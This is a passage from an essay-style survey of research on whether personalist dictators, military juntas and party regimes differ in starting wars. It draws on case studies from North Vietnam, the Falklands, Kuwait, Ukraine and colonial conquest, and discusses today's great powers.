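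Such leaders probably pick up the army's confidence in force without learning first-hand what war is like. The Argentine officers who seized the Falklands in 1982 belonged to an army that had not fought a foreign war since 1870. Kim regards the result as support for Weeks's assumption about officers, although his own study found that military regimes were not especially aggressive once he allowed for their surroundings. The two results are compatible, because many elected leaders have served in the military and many junta officers have seen combat. But leaders with a military background may also come to power more often in dangerous places, which would give the study of leaders the same problem that Kim found in the study of regimes.

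A leader's age also has an effect, which varies by regime type. Horowitz and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, used data on more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that older leaders were generally more likely to start disputes and to escalate them. In personalist regimes, the risk of conflict instead fell as the ruler aged, relative to other regimes.

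The reversal is hard to explain by character alone, since leaders age in much the same way under party rule and personal rule. One possibility is that a young personalist ruler has usually just taken power and still has to prove himself or get rid of rivals. Another is that reckless personalist rulers do not last, so those still in power in old age are mostly the cautious ones. If the second explanation is right, personalist rulers do face consequences for recklessness, but too late to prevent the damage.

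The most ambitious attempt to measure leaders is a scale of hawkishness that covers every national leader from 1875 to 2004. Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders’ Willingness to Use Force*, treated willingness to use force the way examiners treat ability in mathematics. It can't be observed, but it affects which "questions" a person gets right. The questions here are facts about a leader's life, such as whether he served in the army, fought as a rebel or took office irregularly. The chance that leader $i$ has characteristic $j$ is

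$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left[\beta_j(\theta_i - \alpha_j)\right]$$

where $\theta_i$ is the leader's hawkishness, $\alpha_j$ shows how hawkish a leader typically has to be before he has the characteristic, and $\beta_j$ shows how well it separates hawks from doves. To fix the direction of the scale, Carter and Smith told the model that Adolf Hitler belonged near one end and the Dalai Lama near the other.

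The simplest version of Carter and Smith's scale uses 11 facts about a leader's military service, rebellion and irregular entry into office. By their estimates, a leader one standard deviation more hawkish than another has roughly 1.5 times the odds of starting an international crisis in a given year, and 1.3 times the odds of starting a militarized dispute. The scale predicted both better than military service alone.

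A larger version uses 36 facts, including marriages and former jobs. It was often unclear which way these should count, so Carter and Smith checked how each was related to starting disputes. They reversed 14 of them, so that a leader who had never been a lawyer, for example, scored as more hawkish. The larger version's success at predicting disputes is therefore less impressive. The 11-fact version avoids this problem, and it was also better at predicting crises and violent disputes.

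Neither version settles whether bosses are unusually violent men. Two of the scale's components, rebellion and irregular entry, are also common routes to personal power. A researcher who adds the scale to a model of regimes will therefore attribute some of the regime's effect to the leader, or some of the leader's effect to the regime.

Personal rule and the leader's character may not be rival explanations. If personalist systems select aggressive men, as Weeks argues, controlling for character removes part of the effect of personal rule.

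Later work casts more doubt on the other half of the argument, that leaders hold back because people at home would punish them. Carter's *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ* found that hawks and doves respond differently to their chances of staying in office, and that leaders' survival does not fit the common assumption that domestic audiences punish those who start conflicts. Weeks can reply, much as defenders of audience costs do, that leaders who expect punishment don't start such conflicts, but this makes the mechanism very hard to observe.

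### When war produces the dictator

Kim Il Sung was not fully a personalist ruler when he sent his army into South Korea in June 1950, though researchers who sort wars by regime usually count the invasion as the act of one. He needed Stalin's permission to invade, and he shared power with Koreans who had come from the Soviet Union, others who had fought alongside the Chinese communists, and a third group from the southern underground. In December 1950, with his army shattered and Chinese troops doing most of the fighting, he purged Mu Chong, a rival general from the Chinese-aligned group, and blamed him for military failures. After the armistice he had the leader of the southern communists tried and executed. The war had given him scapegoats and an emergency, and he emerged with far more control over the party and the army than he had before.

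A researcher who labels North Korea personalist for its entire history therefore gets the order of events wrong. The usual precaution is to compare each year's disputes with the previous year's regime type, as Kim's study did, but this doesn't help if the label never changes. North Korea's label for 1949 already reflects what Kim Il Sung did in 1950 and afterwards.

Joseph Wright, who worked with Geddes on the 2014 classification, has produced a measure that addresses this by scoring personalism separately for every year. It covers the same 280 regimes from 1946 to 2010 and rests on eight yes-or-no items. Four concern offices and the party:

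- whether people get high office through loyalty to the leader
- whether he created his own party after taking power
- whether he controls appointments to the party's executive committee
- whether that committee is missing or merely approves his decisions

The other four concern armed force:

- whether he personally controls the security services
- whether he promotes officers for loyalty or because they share his ethnic, regional or religious background
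- whether he has set up a guard or paramilitary force of his own
- whether he imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial

A statistical model much like the one behind the hawkishness scale combines the answers into a single score, giving more weight to the items that best distinguish personalist rulers from others. The score has no cutoff, so a ruler with half the signs of personal rule no longer has to be classified as either a boss or a machine leader.

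Yearly scores let researchers use Weeks's dispute model with fixed effects without depending on the few countries that switched between her types. If a leader takes over the secret police in his fifth year and sets up a private guard in his eighth, each step provides evidence, and researchers can see whether his disputes came before or after it. Disputes should become more frequent after the score rises if personal rule causes conflict, but if war produces personal rule, the score should rise after the fighting starts, as it would have in North Korea.

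Even when personal control comes before aggression, that order doesn't prove that it caused the aggression, because a ruler who is planning a war may first remove the people who would object. Hitler already wanted to expand when he got rid of his war minister and the head of the army in early 1938, a few months after both had raised doubts about his plans. The items also describe how a ruler treats the people around him, and a ruler who fears a coup may do most of these things in a year when he also faces a foreign threat.

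### Who started 38 wars

Almost all of this evidence concerns disputes. Mukhametov (2026), in *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule*, went back to wars and classified the states that started 38 of them between 1946 and 2007. The initiator here is the state whose forces made the first substantial attack. In the later version of Geddes's data, the shares were:

| Regime of the initiator | Share of wars | Approximate number |
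|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 32% | 12 |
| Party regime | 29% | 11 |
| Personalist dictatorship | 18% | 7 |
| Military regime | 16% | 6 |
| Monarchy | 5% | 2 |

Mukhametov concludes that personalist dictatorships start more wars than military regimes, but the difference is a single war, and party regimes started more than either. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how many states each type of regime governed. If personalist dictators governed about a fifth of the world's states over the period and started wars at the average rate, they would have started seven or eight of the 38 wars, and they started seven. Military regimes, with perhaps a tenth of the states, would have started about four, but they started six. On this rough estimate, personalist rulers were no more likely than average to start a war.

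This result depends heavily on how the regimes are classified. Mukhametov argues that several of the "military regimes" were really ruled by one man, including Pakistan under Ayub Khan in 1965, Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser in 1969 and Syria under Hafez al-Assad in 1973. Moving those three would raise the personalist total from seven to ten. He would also move El Salvador in 1969 to the party regimes, because its president had won an election as a party's candidate. By his count, the Falklands War is the only one that a collegial junta clearly started. The party regimes' total also includes wars under unconstrained leaders like Mao.

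Ten wars out of 38 would be more than personalist rulers' assumed share, but chance could easily account for the difference. The count is too small to tell us whether personalist rulers start more wars than other dictators. Mukhametov's findings fit Kim's argument rather better, since he found a territorial dispute behind every war that a military government started. However, he didn't look at how many military governments had such disputes and stayed at peace.

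### Which claims survive

The difference between bosses and machines has held up best. Kim ran 12 models of disputes between pairs of states, using two definitions of the initiator, with and without controls for rivalry, and with and without separate baselines. In all 12, his coefficients imply that a boss has between 1.7 and 2.2 times a machine's odds of starting a dispute. That is close to the range that seemed plausible from Weeks's two models, even though Kim used a different classification, which moves Stalin and Mao from one group to the other.

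The estimate is less secure than 12 similar results suggest, because they all use the same few civilian personalist rulers. In the models of pairs of countries, Kim allowed for repeated observations of the same pair but not of the same country, so one aggressive ruler with 150 possible targets can look like many independent cases. His models by country and year handle this better. In those, bosses started 1.3 to 1.5 times as many disputes as machines, and their lead over the military regimes was not always statistically significant.

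Personal rule seems to matter much less when soldiers are in charge. Across the same 12 models, a strongman's odds of starting a dispute ranged from 15% below a junta's to about 60% above. Weeks's figures showed the same weakness. The finding that unchecked rulers start more conflicts therefore rests mainly on civilian rulers, and the evidence does not establish that it applies to a general who rules alone.

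The belief that military regimes are aggressive by nature has held up worst. Much of their aggression seems to come from the borders they had to defend, and how much is left to explain depends on the model used. Machines may still start as few disputes as democracies, but only if the definition excludes regimes whose party leaders nobody could remove.

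## How four regimes decided on war, and personal rule in today's great powers

Counts of disputes cannot show what a ruler believed when he attacked or whether anyone around him could have objected. Jessica Weeks looked for evidence of both in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), which grew out of her earlier articles. She studied two bosses (Stalin and Saddam Hussein), two juntas (Argentina and interwar Japan) and two machines (North Vietnam and the Soviet Union under Khrushchev).

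The book also compares how wars ended. Machines won about as often as democracies, while bosses and strongmen were more likely to lose. Juntas lost three of their eight wars, which would put them somewhere in between. But in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), a discussion of the book, Alex Weisiger points out that Japan fought four of those eight wars and that Weeks counted three of the four as draws. If Japan's wars are counted as one long defeat, as Weeks counted Germany's in the same period, juntas lost three of five wars.

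Hein Goemans objects in the same roundtable that a case study of one regime can't show what a different regime would have done. To show that Saddam's personal rule caused the invasion of Kuwait, Weeks would have to argue that Iraq under a politburo would not have invaded, and Goemans finds no such systematic comparison in the book. The cases are more useful for checking whether leaders and their colleagues behaved as the theory predicts.

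### North Vietnam's divided Politburo

After the partition of Vietnam in 1954, the communist leaders in Hanoi argued for years about how far to support an armed uprising in the South. According to Vu, in *North Vietnam’s Road to War*, they worried that renewed fighting could provoke American intervention, and they wanted to stay aligned with the Soviet camp. Le Duan, who became the party's leader around the end of the 1950s, came to favour sending northern troops to win the war quickly. Grossheim, in *Domestic Politics in the Democratic Republic of Vietnam, 1963–1968*, writes that General Vo Nguyen Giap and others feared this would bring the Americans in, and preferred a long guerrilla war. The two sides clashed at a Central Committee meeting at the end of 1963. Le Duan's side won, and American combat troops landed in 1965.

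The decision fits what Weeks expects of a machine in one respect, because the country's most famous general put the main objection to his colleagues. That objection turned out to be correct. Weeks also says the leadership consulted widely during the war, and Weisiger is persuaded that this largely explains why its strategy worked.

A regime is a machine if others in it can remove the leader, and it is less clear that anyone could have removed Le Duan. Nguyen (2017), in *Vietnam, 1967*, writes that he ruled the party "with an iron fist" until his death in 1986. Nguyen's earlier book, *Hanoi's War* (2012), describes how rivals in the Politburo fell into disgrace in the 1950s, which let Le Duan's deputy, Le Duc Tho, carry out a purge. *Hanoi’s Politburo at War, 1969–1975* also says that Le Duan controlled the Politburo, and calls him an admirer of Stalin. In 1967 the security services arrested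 a number of officials and officers whom they linked to critics of the war, including some close to Giap.

Le Duan's worst gamble was the Tet Offensive of 1968. The communists lost tens of thousands of lives, and the offensive failed to set off the uprising he had hoped for in southern cities, yet he kept his position. His colleagues may have been unable to punish him, and they may also have seen little reason to, since the offensive helped turn American opinion against the war and North Vietnam eventually won.

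So the case is better evidence that discussion improves a strategy than that a politburo prevents wars. Le Duan did not always favor escalation. A CIA analysis written after the 1973 ceasefire identifies earlier periods, such as 1955 to 1957 and 1961 to 1962, when he seemed to agree that the North had nothing to gain by stepping up the fighting. The prospect of facing the United States and the need for Soviet support may have restrained him at least as much as his colleagues did.

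### The Argentine junta in 1982

Argentina's junta consisted of the commanders of the army, navy and air force. Leopoldo Galtieri, the army commander, became president in December 1981 with the support of the navy commander, Jorge Anaya. According to histories that Goemans cites, Anaya demanded action to recover the Falkland Islands in return, and the junta decided on 6 January 1982 to go ahead with an invasion. Anaya was also the person best placed to object to the invasion.

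The officers expected Britain to protest and then accept the loss. Weisiger thinks this was a reasonable guess. In secret talks, British officials had said they would give up the islands if the inhabitants agreed, and had complained about the inhabitants' reluctance. Britain would also have to land troops thousands of miles from home, without a base nearby, to take the islands back. Weeks replies that when information is poor, leaders can find good reasons for many choices. She thinks civilians with the same information would have taken the dispute to the United Nations, where many countries supported decolonization, and would have thought harder about the political pressure on the British government to fight.

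Goemans applies his argument about leaders' fates to Galtieri, who he thinks feared what would happen to him if Anaya turned against him. Of the 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982, about 38% fell in coups or other irregular ways, and three quarters of those suffered exile, prison or death. But these figures cover every kind of regime, and Weeks found that leaders replaced by a collegial junta usually came to little harm. She adds that Galtieri went to prison only after democracy returned, and for invading the Falklands.

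On either account, Galtieri had a domestic audience that wanted the islands. British forces recaptured them on 14 June, and his fellow generals forced him out within days. They could punish him, but that gave him no reason to avoid a war that they favoured and expected to win.

This supports Weeks's claim that officers are a poor check on a leader, although confidence in force can't be the whole explanation. Weisiger notes that in the same years the junta accepted mediation in a dispute with Chile over the Beagle Channel, even though the outcome was unfavourable. Chile would certainly have fought, whereas Britain seemed unlikely to. A review reposted on Diplomatizzando considers Argentina and Japan Weeks's strongest cases on why wars start, because in both countries the military gained power and then became more confident that force would break a diplomatic deadlock. Weisiger, however, finds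 the two juntas less convincing than her other cases.

Japan shows that an audience of officers can be dangerous even under a civilian leader. Alexander Downes points out in the roundtable that the Japanese army and navy could each bring down any cabinet by withdrawing its minister. In 1931, army officers in Manchuria defied the prime minister's orders and provoked a war there. Weeks counts Japan as a junta by 1937 because the prime minister, though a civilian, depended on the military. Downes would rather treat such governments as a separate type, in which leaders may lose office for opposing a war. Either way, a civilian politburo can be expected to keep a country out of wars only if it controls the army.

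### Bad information and indifference to defeat

Saddam Hussein in 1990 and Vladimir Putin in 2022 each attacked a weaker neighbour and ended up in a much harder war than he had planned. Weeks would say that such rulers accept bad odds because they are unlikely to lose power if defeated. But a ruler may also be badly informed. If he appoints people for their loyalty and punishes those who contradict him, his subordinates learn to withhold bad news. He then overestimates his chances and may start a war he would have avoided had he known the truth.

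Flattery can mislead a ruler about his enemies' intentions as well as his chances of winning. A suspicious ruler's subordinates may find it safest to confirm his suspicions, and he may come to believe that his enemies will destroy him if he does nothing.

The earlier condition for attacking can separate these errors. It weighs the likely gains against the losses from fighting, the risk of defeat and the value of the status quo. Suppose victory is worth 10 to a leader and his real chance of winning is 30%.

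| The leader | Believed chance of winning | Costs of fighting | Cost of defeat | Value of leaving things as they are | Net benefit of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is well informed and fears defeat | 30% | 4 | 8 | 0 | −6.6 |
| Hears that victory is likely | 80% | 4 | 8 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Hears that peace will ruin him | 30% | 4 | 8 | −8 | 1.4 |
| Is well informed and has little to lose | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |

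Of the four regimes, all but the first go to war. An honest intelligence chief could have changed the minds of the two misinformed leaders, but not of the one with little to lose. The two kinds of ruler are also likely to prepare differently. A ruler who wrongly expects an easy victory will plan for a short war and be surprised by the difficulty. One who knows the odds and doesn't mind them has no reason to be surprised.

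Rivalry can cut a leader off from information as effectively as fear. Downes, drawing on the political scientist Risa Brooks, describes how Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, competed for power with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, before the 1967 war with Israel. Amer controlled the intelligence agencies, which were so busy spying on Nasser and his allies that they learned little about the Israeli army. Amer also sent troops into the Sinai without consulting Nasser.

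### Saddam Hussein and Kuwait

The invasion of Kuwait is unusually well documented because American forces captured a large part of the Iraqi state's records in 2003, including tapes of Saddam's meetings. *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma’arik (The Mother of All Battles)* (Woods, 2008) and *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell, 2023) both rely on these records.

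Iraq ended its war with Iran about $80 billion in debt, and Kuwait was pumping more oil than its quota allowed, which lowered the price. Saddam claimed that every dollar off the price of a barrel cost Iraq $1 billion a year. On 27 June 1990 he met his closest advisers to discuss what to do. His planners worked out both a full invasion and a limited operation to seize two islands and a strip of land up to 50 kilometres deep. According to Chardell, the limited operation was more likely until late July. Saddam and a handful of officials made the final decision just before midnight on 1 August, and Iraqi troops crossed the border within hours. The army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, later said that he heard about the invasion only after it had begun.

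A few days later Saddam asked his ministers what they thought of annexing Kuwait. In the recording that Woods quotes, the agriculture minister called the conquest more than a miracle, and the minister for religious affairs compared Saddam to Saladin. None of the quoted replies warned that the United States might drive Iraq out. The recording is weak evidence about the decision, since by then it was too late to object. According to The AVA, a Californian newspaper, foreign minister Tariq Aziz could only hint at the danger beforehand, by suggesting that Iraq invade Saudi Arabia as well. If so, he hid his doubts well, since years later he still defended the invasion as Iraq's only choice.

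Weeks presents the invasion as the gamble of an ambitious man who did not fear punishment, but Chardell thinks Saddam acted mostly out of fear. As Soviet power declined, Saddam expected the United States to dominate the world for about five years. He believed that America, Israel and Kuwait were working together to wreck Iraq's economy ahead of an Israeli air strike. He said much the same in private as in public, and American, Arab and Israeli officials all concluded that he meant it. His fears had some basis, since Israel had bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and the United States had secretly sold weapons to Iran during its war with Iraq.

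The people around Saddam encouraged these fears. In September 1989 his half-brother Barzan al-Tikriti sent him a letter about an American campaign against Iraq that supposedly included manipulating oil prices. Barzan even wondered whether a new alliance of Iraq, Egypt, Jordan and Yemen was an American plot. In May 1990 military intelligence warned in detail of an imminent Israeli strike, and its account of American motives closely followed the one Saddam had given in a speech in February. Wafiq al-Samarrai, a senior intelligence officer, later wrote that he had doubted the rumours of a strike and thought they came from the Palestine Liberation Organization. By then he had broken with Saddam and had reason to present himself as sceptical, but if his account is true, the agency gave Saddam a confident warning that at least one of its senior officers doubted.

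Saddam's view of his chances is harder to establish. He thought Americans tired of war quickly, and in February 1990 he recalled how they had left Lebanon after losing some marines. In April he told the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat that Iraq was ready to fight America, and that he did not judge a nation's strength by counting its planes and guns, though Woods suspects he was partly performing for the cameras. According to a summary that military intelligence wrote after the war, the agency reported on 25 July that the United States had declared it would help Kuwait. The agency would have wanted to show that it had given warning, but if the summary is accurate, at least some bad news was available before the invasion.

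The Iraqi army was poorly prepared and lacked basic maps of Kuwait. *Emotion, Revolutionary States, and Conflict Initiation* cites the missing maps as a sign that Saddam was not an opportunist waiting for his chance, but secrecy and haste could explain them just as well. Woods reproduces aerial photographs of targets in Kuwait City that the Iraqi air force had taken by 11 July.

Saddam's behaviour after the invasion looks more like indifference to defeat. Over the next five months he watched the United States and its allies assemble an army of several hundred thousand in Saudi Arabia, which no subordinate could have hidden from him. He may still have hoped that heavy casualties would make the Americans give up, or feared that retreating would make him look weak enough to be overthrown. But he could have withdrawn, and he chose to fight against plainly bad odds. After the defeat, revolts broke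 out in most of Iraq's provinces, and he survived because his elite Republican Guard stayed loyal and put them down.

The records support both explanations, at different stages. Saddam decided to invade because he overestimated the danger he was in, a belief his officials reinforced. His decision to stay in Kuwait is easier to explain by his expectation that defeat would do him little harm. A politburo might well have shared his fear of Israel, as many other Arab governments did, but it would probably have been harder to convince that seizing Kuwait would make Iraq safer.

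### Putin and Ukraine

Historians have no captured archive for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so they rely on public events, leaks and later reporting. Putin appears to have made the decision with very few people. On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, he had state television show a Security Council meeting in which he asked members one by one whether Russia should recognize two separatist territories in eastern Ukraine. Nobody in the broadcast asked what losses a war would bring, and when the head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, stumbled over his answer, Putin interrupted and told him to speak plainly.

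*A New Era of Strongman Rulers Is Upon Us* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2025) gives the usual explanation, that Putin misjudged Ukraine badly because he had surrounded himself with sycophants. Russia's preparations fit this well. It sent fewer than 200,000 troops into a country of about 40 million people, on several fronts at once, apparently expecting the government in Kyiv to fall within days. It also left about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves where Western governments could freeze them, and they did so almost immediately. A ruler who expected a long war and didn't care about the losses would have moved the reserves first.

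According to Ukrainian and Western officials, the Russian security service responsible for Ukraine had told the Kremlin that resistance would be weak. But sycophancy can't fully explain the mistake, because American intelligence agencies, which had no need to please Putin, also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Both governments overrated the Russian army and underrated the Ukrainians' will to fight. Putin had also taken Crimea in 2014 with almost no fighting and bearable sanctions, and a committee of independent-minded officials could have drawn the wrong lesson from that too.

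Some of the relevant information did reach Putin. In November 2021 the American government sent the director of the CIA to Moscow to warn of the consequences of an invasion. Putin either didn't believe the warning or thought a quick victory would make it irrelevant.

After the plan failed, he withdrew his troops from around Kyiv within six weeks, concentrated on the east and south, and kept fighting. The war was still going on in November 2026, and far more Russians had died than he could have expected at the start. By then he knew what the war was like, so poor information explains his persistence much less well than it explains the invasion. He has also had little trouble staying in power. The most serious challenge came in June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow. Prigozhin called it off within a day and died in a plane crash two months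 later.

The idea that the ruler overrated his chances has more support in the Russian case than in the Iraqi one. In both cases, the ruler's safety at home seems to better explain why he continued a failing war than why he started it. That safety may still have contributed to the decision to start the war, since a leader who expected to lose office if the war failed would have had more reason to look for bad news beforehand.

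### Do personalist leaders now run all three great powers?

*The Personalist Global Order* (Gunitsky and Sinanoglu, January 2026) argues that the leaders of China, Russia and the United States all take gambles and have removed the people who would tell them no. In an interview about the article (*Seva Gunitsky on the Personalist Global Order*, Telling the Future), Gunitsky defines personalism as a system in which the leader hollows out the party, the army and the bureaucracy and rules through a small circle chosen for loyalty. He contrasts this with the Soviet Union under Leonid Brezhnev and China after Mao, dictatorships that made decisions collectively. He thinks this is the first time since the 1930s that personalist leaders have run several of the most powerful countries at once.

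Putin is easy to classify as a personal ruler, and the evidence that Xi Jinping is one is also strong. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit. In 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader, with allies in the other seats of the Politburo's Standing Committee and no obvious successor. He has also purged the army's high command. The Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, had seven members in 2022. The party expelled one of the commission's two vice-chairmen in October 2025 and put the other, Zhang Youxia, under investigation in January 2026, which left only Xi and one general.

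Several items in Wright's measure of personalism fit this record, including control over appointments to the party's top committee and the punishment of officers. Others don't, since Xi did not found his own party. No outsider knows whether senior officials could still remove him, and repeated purges may mean that he sees threats among them. But the purges make it harder to treat China as the machine it was when Weeks wrote. In his introduction to the 2016 roundtable, Dan Reiter inferred from her findings that China was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. That inference depended on China having a collective leadership. Weisiger's preliminary analysis also weakened it by suggesting that the peacefulness of machines came mainly from non-communist ones such as Mexico and Tanzania.

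The purges may also worsen the information problem. Zhang was one of the few senior Chinese officers with combat experience, having fought in the wars with Vietnam. His replacement will know what happened to him, and may hesitate to tell Xi that an invasion of Taiwan would fail. In the short run, though, the loss of its commanders makes the army less ready to invade.

The United States is much harder to fit into the category, since American voters regularly replace presidents. Gunitsky says that Donald Trump is "still facing legal constraints", and speaks of personalist tendencies within a democracy. When the interviewer asked about Franklin Roosevelt, who broke the custom of serving only two terms, Gunitsky agreed that Roosevelt had shown such tendencies too. If the term covers both Roosevelt and Stalin, findings about dictators like Stalin don't necessarily apply to everyone it describes.

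The political scientist Erica Frantz emphasizes parties. In an interview with Gultasli, *The Rise of Personalist Leaders Is Fueling Unpredictable Global Conflict*, she says that Trump did not create the Republican Party but had it fully under his control by 2024. An American president has two domestic audiences, voters and Congress, and controlling his party largely frees him from the second. Voters can punish him or his party at elections. Between elections only Congress can remove him, and removal takes two thirds of the Senate, so it is practically impossible while his own party stays loyal.

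American courts can restrain a president, but they do so least in decisions about war. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, which no Russian or Chinese court could have done to its ruler. But American judges have long avoided ruling on whether a president may use force abroad. According to Goddard and Newman (2025), the United States under Trump makes deals with rivals such as Russia and China and targets allies such as Canada and Denmark, and its policy often serves narrow personal interests.

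Frantz and her co-authors also argue, much as Weeks did in 2008, that such leaders' threats lack credibility. Their example is Putin ignoring Trump's repeated ultimatums over a ceasefire. The later doubts about audience costs apply to this argument too.

### When voters push leaders towards conflict

Elections don't necessarily make a belligerent leader more careful. In *Right-Wing Populist Leaders, Nationalist Rhetoric, and Dispute Initiation in International Politics*, Joo, Bolte and colleagues (2025) studied leaders from 1886 to 2014 who told their people that foreigners had wronged the nation and that it should take revenge. Such leaders were more likely to start militarized disputes, but only in participatory democracies, where citizens and their associations take an active part in politics. In a summary of the study, Bolte suggests that an elected leader who talks this way stirs up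 supporters who then expect him to act, while nobody will hold a dictator to his words.

Joo and colleagues tested part of this explanation with survey experiments in India and Japan. Nationalist rhetoric raised confidence in the leader who used it, and not only among right-wing voters. The experiments don't show that these people would later punish him for doing nothing, though fear of that punishment is what would push him into a dispute. The leaders may also differ from the start, since someone who wins an election on a promise of revenge may believe in it, while many dictators may use such language only for show.

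There is little other evidence on populists, and Destradi and Plagemann (2024), in *Do Populists Escalate International Disputes?*, call it inconclusive. They expect populists to escalate a dispute mainly when those leaders use it to mobilize supporters at home and have concentrated decisions about it in their own hands. If the two scholars are right, a leader like Trump combines two dangers that research on dictatorships treats separately: a domestic audience that may want confrontation and advisers who can't easily prevent it.

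### The use of force up to late 2026

In October 2025, Frantz and colleagues listed examples of risk-taking by all three leaders: the invasion of Ukraine, Chinese military pressure in the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait, American killings of alleged drug smugglers in the Caribbean, and Trump's threats against Venezuela. In January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The United States also fought a war with Iran. Stephens (2026) complains in *Trump, Putin and Xi. Two losers and winner* that the war failed to topple the government in Tehran or secure the flow of oil through the Strait of Hormuz.

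Someone worried about personalism would have predicted these events, but other explanations also fit. American presidents often used force before anyone called them personalist. In 1989 George H. W. Bush, a conventional president with experienced advisers, invaded Panama and brought its ruler, Manuel Noriega, to Florida for trial. Showing that personal rule made the difference in 2026 would require evidence that a president with independent advisers would have left Maduro and Iran alone.

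The war with Iran does not look like a case of hidden information either. Stephens writes that many people had predicted its failure, and an American president can read such predictions in the newspapers. If Trump expected a better result, he did so despite warnings he had heard or could easily have heard.

The Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections of November 2026, which Stephens attributes largely to the war and the rise in oil prices. Voters can therefore still punish a president's party for a war, as they could not in Iraq or Russia. But they did so after the war had gone wrong, and the Constitution already barred Trump from another term. Trump met Xi and Putin in China that November, and Bryant (2026) reports in *Trump and the authoritarian bros* that their talks brought no breakthrough on Ukraine or Iran.

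China's record fits the theory least well. Its last major war was the invasion of Vietnam in 1979, when it had a collective leadership, and Xi has not started one in 14 years in power. China has had confrontations under him, including a 2020 clash on the Indian border that killed at least 24 soldiers, and has held large military exercises around Taiwan. Xi may simply be cautious, however much freedom he has at home. He may also have been waiting while his forces grow, or may not have wanted to fight the United States.

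## How states behaved when no opponent could stop them

Xi may have left Taiwan alone partly because the United States might fight for it. Almost every ruler in the statistical studies faced a similar danger, since his target could resist or find allies. The studies therefore do not show why constrained leaders start fewer disputes. A leader's colleagues should restrain him against any opponent if they dislike force itself, but they may let him attack anyone too weak to fight back if they mainly dislike losing.

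No state has ever been free of resistance everywhere, but a few have come close in one region or for a few years.

### Colonial conquest

Elected governments did much of the conquering in the nineteenth century. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023) lists the wars that European states and other great powers fought between 1816 and 2003 against peoples outside Europe who did not count as sovereign states. It counts wars in which the fighting killed at least 1,000 people. About nine such wars began per decade, compared with five wars between states.

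His appendix, *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, lists every state that took part. The entries for wars that began between 1871 and 1899, when Britain, France and the United States all had elected governments, add up as follows:

| Colonial power | Government at home | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Elected, with a growing share of men voting | 22 |
| France | Elected republic | 13 |
| United States | Elected republic | 5 |
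| Russia | Autocratic monarchy | 5 |
| Spain, Italy and Portugal | Monarchies with narrow or manipulated elections | 8 |
| Australia, Belgium, Japan and the Netherlands | Various | 6 |

Britain, France and the United States account for 40 of the 59 entries. This doesn't mean elections made them aggressive, because Britain had the largest navy and the longest colonial frontiers, which gave it more occasions to fight, and many of the entries are rebellions against existing rule. *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace* (Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen, 2003) found that democracies fought more colonial wars than other states, but that the link disappeared after controlling for other differences. There is also little sign that elections held democracies back during the age of conquest.

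The list also leaves out the conquests that met the least resistance, because they caused fewer than 1,000 deaths. American residents overthrew the queen of Hawaii in 1893 while American marines stood by, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. The list includes neither event. A count of wars is therefore a worse measure of aggression when the victims resist less.

The Battle of Omdurman in Sudan shows how one-sided the fighting could be. On 2 September 1898, about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under the British general Herbert Kitchener met some 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, which had ruled most of the country since the 1880s. Kitchener had machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats on the Nile. His army killed about 11,000 Mahdist soldiers in a morning and lost 48 men.

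British voters lost so little in a war as one-sided as the battle of Omdurman that they had hardly any of Kant's reasons to hesitate, and they might share in the profits. Fearon's model in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* generally implies that democracies able to profit from colonies will be more prone to conflict than other democracies.

Colonial powers were also harsher towards weak opponents than towards other states. MacDonald found that they targeted civilians in 76% of their colonial wars, while states in interstate wars did so in 31% of cases. He attributes this partly to guerrilla tactics and partly to racial prejudice and reliance on settlers and local militias.

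Elected governments sometimes gave way when they met strong resistance. In 1881 the Boers, settlers of mostly Dutch descent, defeated a British force at Majuba Hill in southern Africa. The British cabinet restored their self-government because it feared that the conflict would spread. In 1896 Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army at Adwa, and Italy's prime minister resigned within days. Britain also had less freedom to act against other European powers than against the Mahdists. A few weeks after Omdurman, Kitchener sailed up the Nile to Fashoda and found a small French expedition there. Britain and France came close to war before France withdrew.

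In Belgium, King Leopold II could do little without his ministers, but he answered to no parliament in the Congo Free State, his personal possession from 1885 to 1908. His agents there took hostages and killed people to make villages collect rubber. Estimates of the resulting loss of population range from about one million to ten million. The worst abuses declined after the Belgian parliament took over the colony.

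This is weaker evidence than it seems that accountability matters even where the victims can't resist. The French Republic handed much of the neighbouring French Congo to private companies that used similar methods, with similarly terrible results. Voters in Paris could have stopped the companies, but most knew or cared little about what was happening in the colony.

After 1945, regime type did make a difference. Ravlo and her colleagues found that democracies fought colonial wars less often than other states did. Goldsmith and He (2008) studied colonies' paths to independence between 1900 and 1994 and found that democratic empires were significantly less likely to go to war with their colonies. Portugal, a dictatorship until 1974, fought long wars to keep Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau after Britain had given up most of its empire. But France was a democracy when it fought in Indochina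 and Algeria.

Elections alone probably don't explain this change, since Britain and France held elections throughout their conquests. Ravlo and her colleagues suspect that Europeans had come to see other peoples differently. Colonial peoples had also become harder to defeat, with better weapons, mass movements and sometimes Soviet or Chinese help. Elected governments may have responded sooner to the rising losses and expense.

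### The American nuclear monopoly

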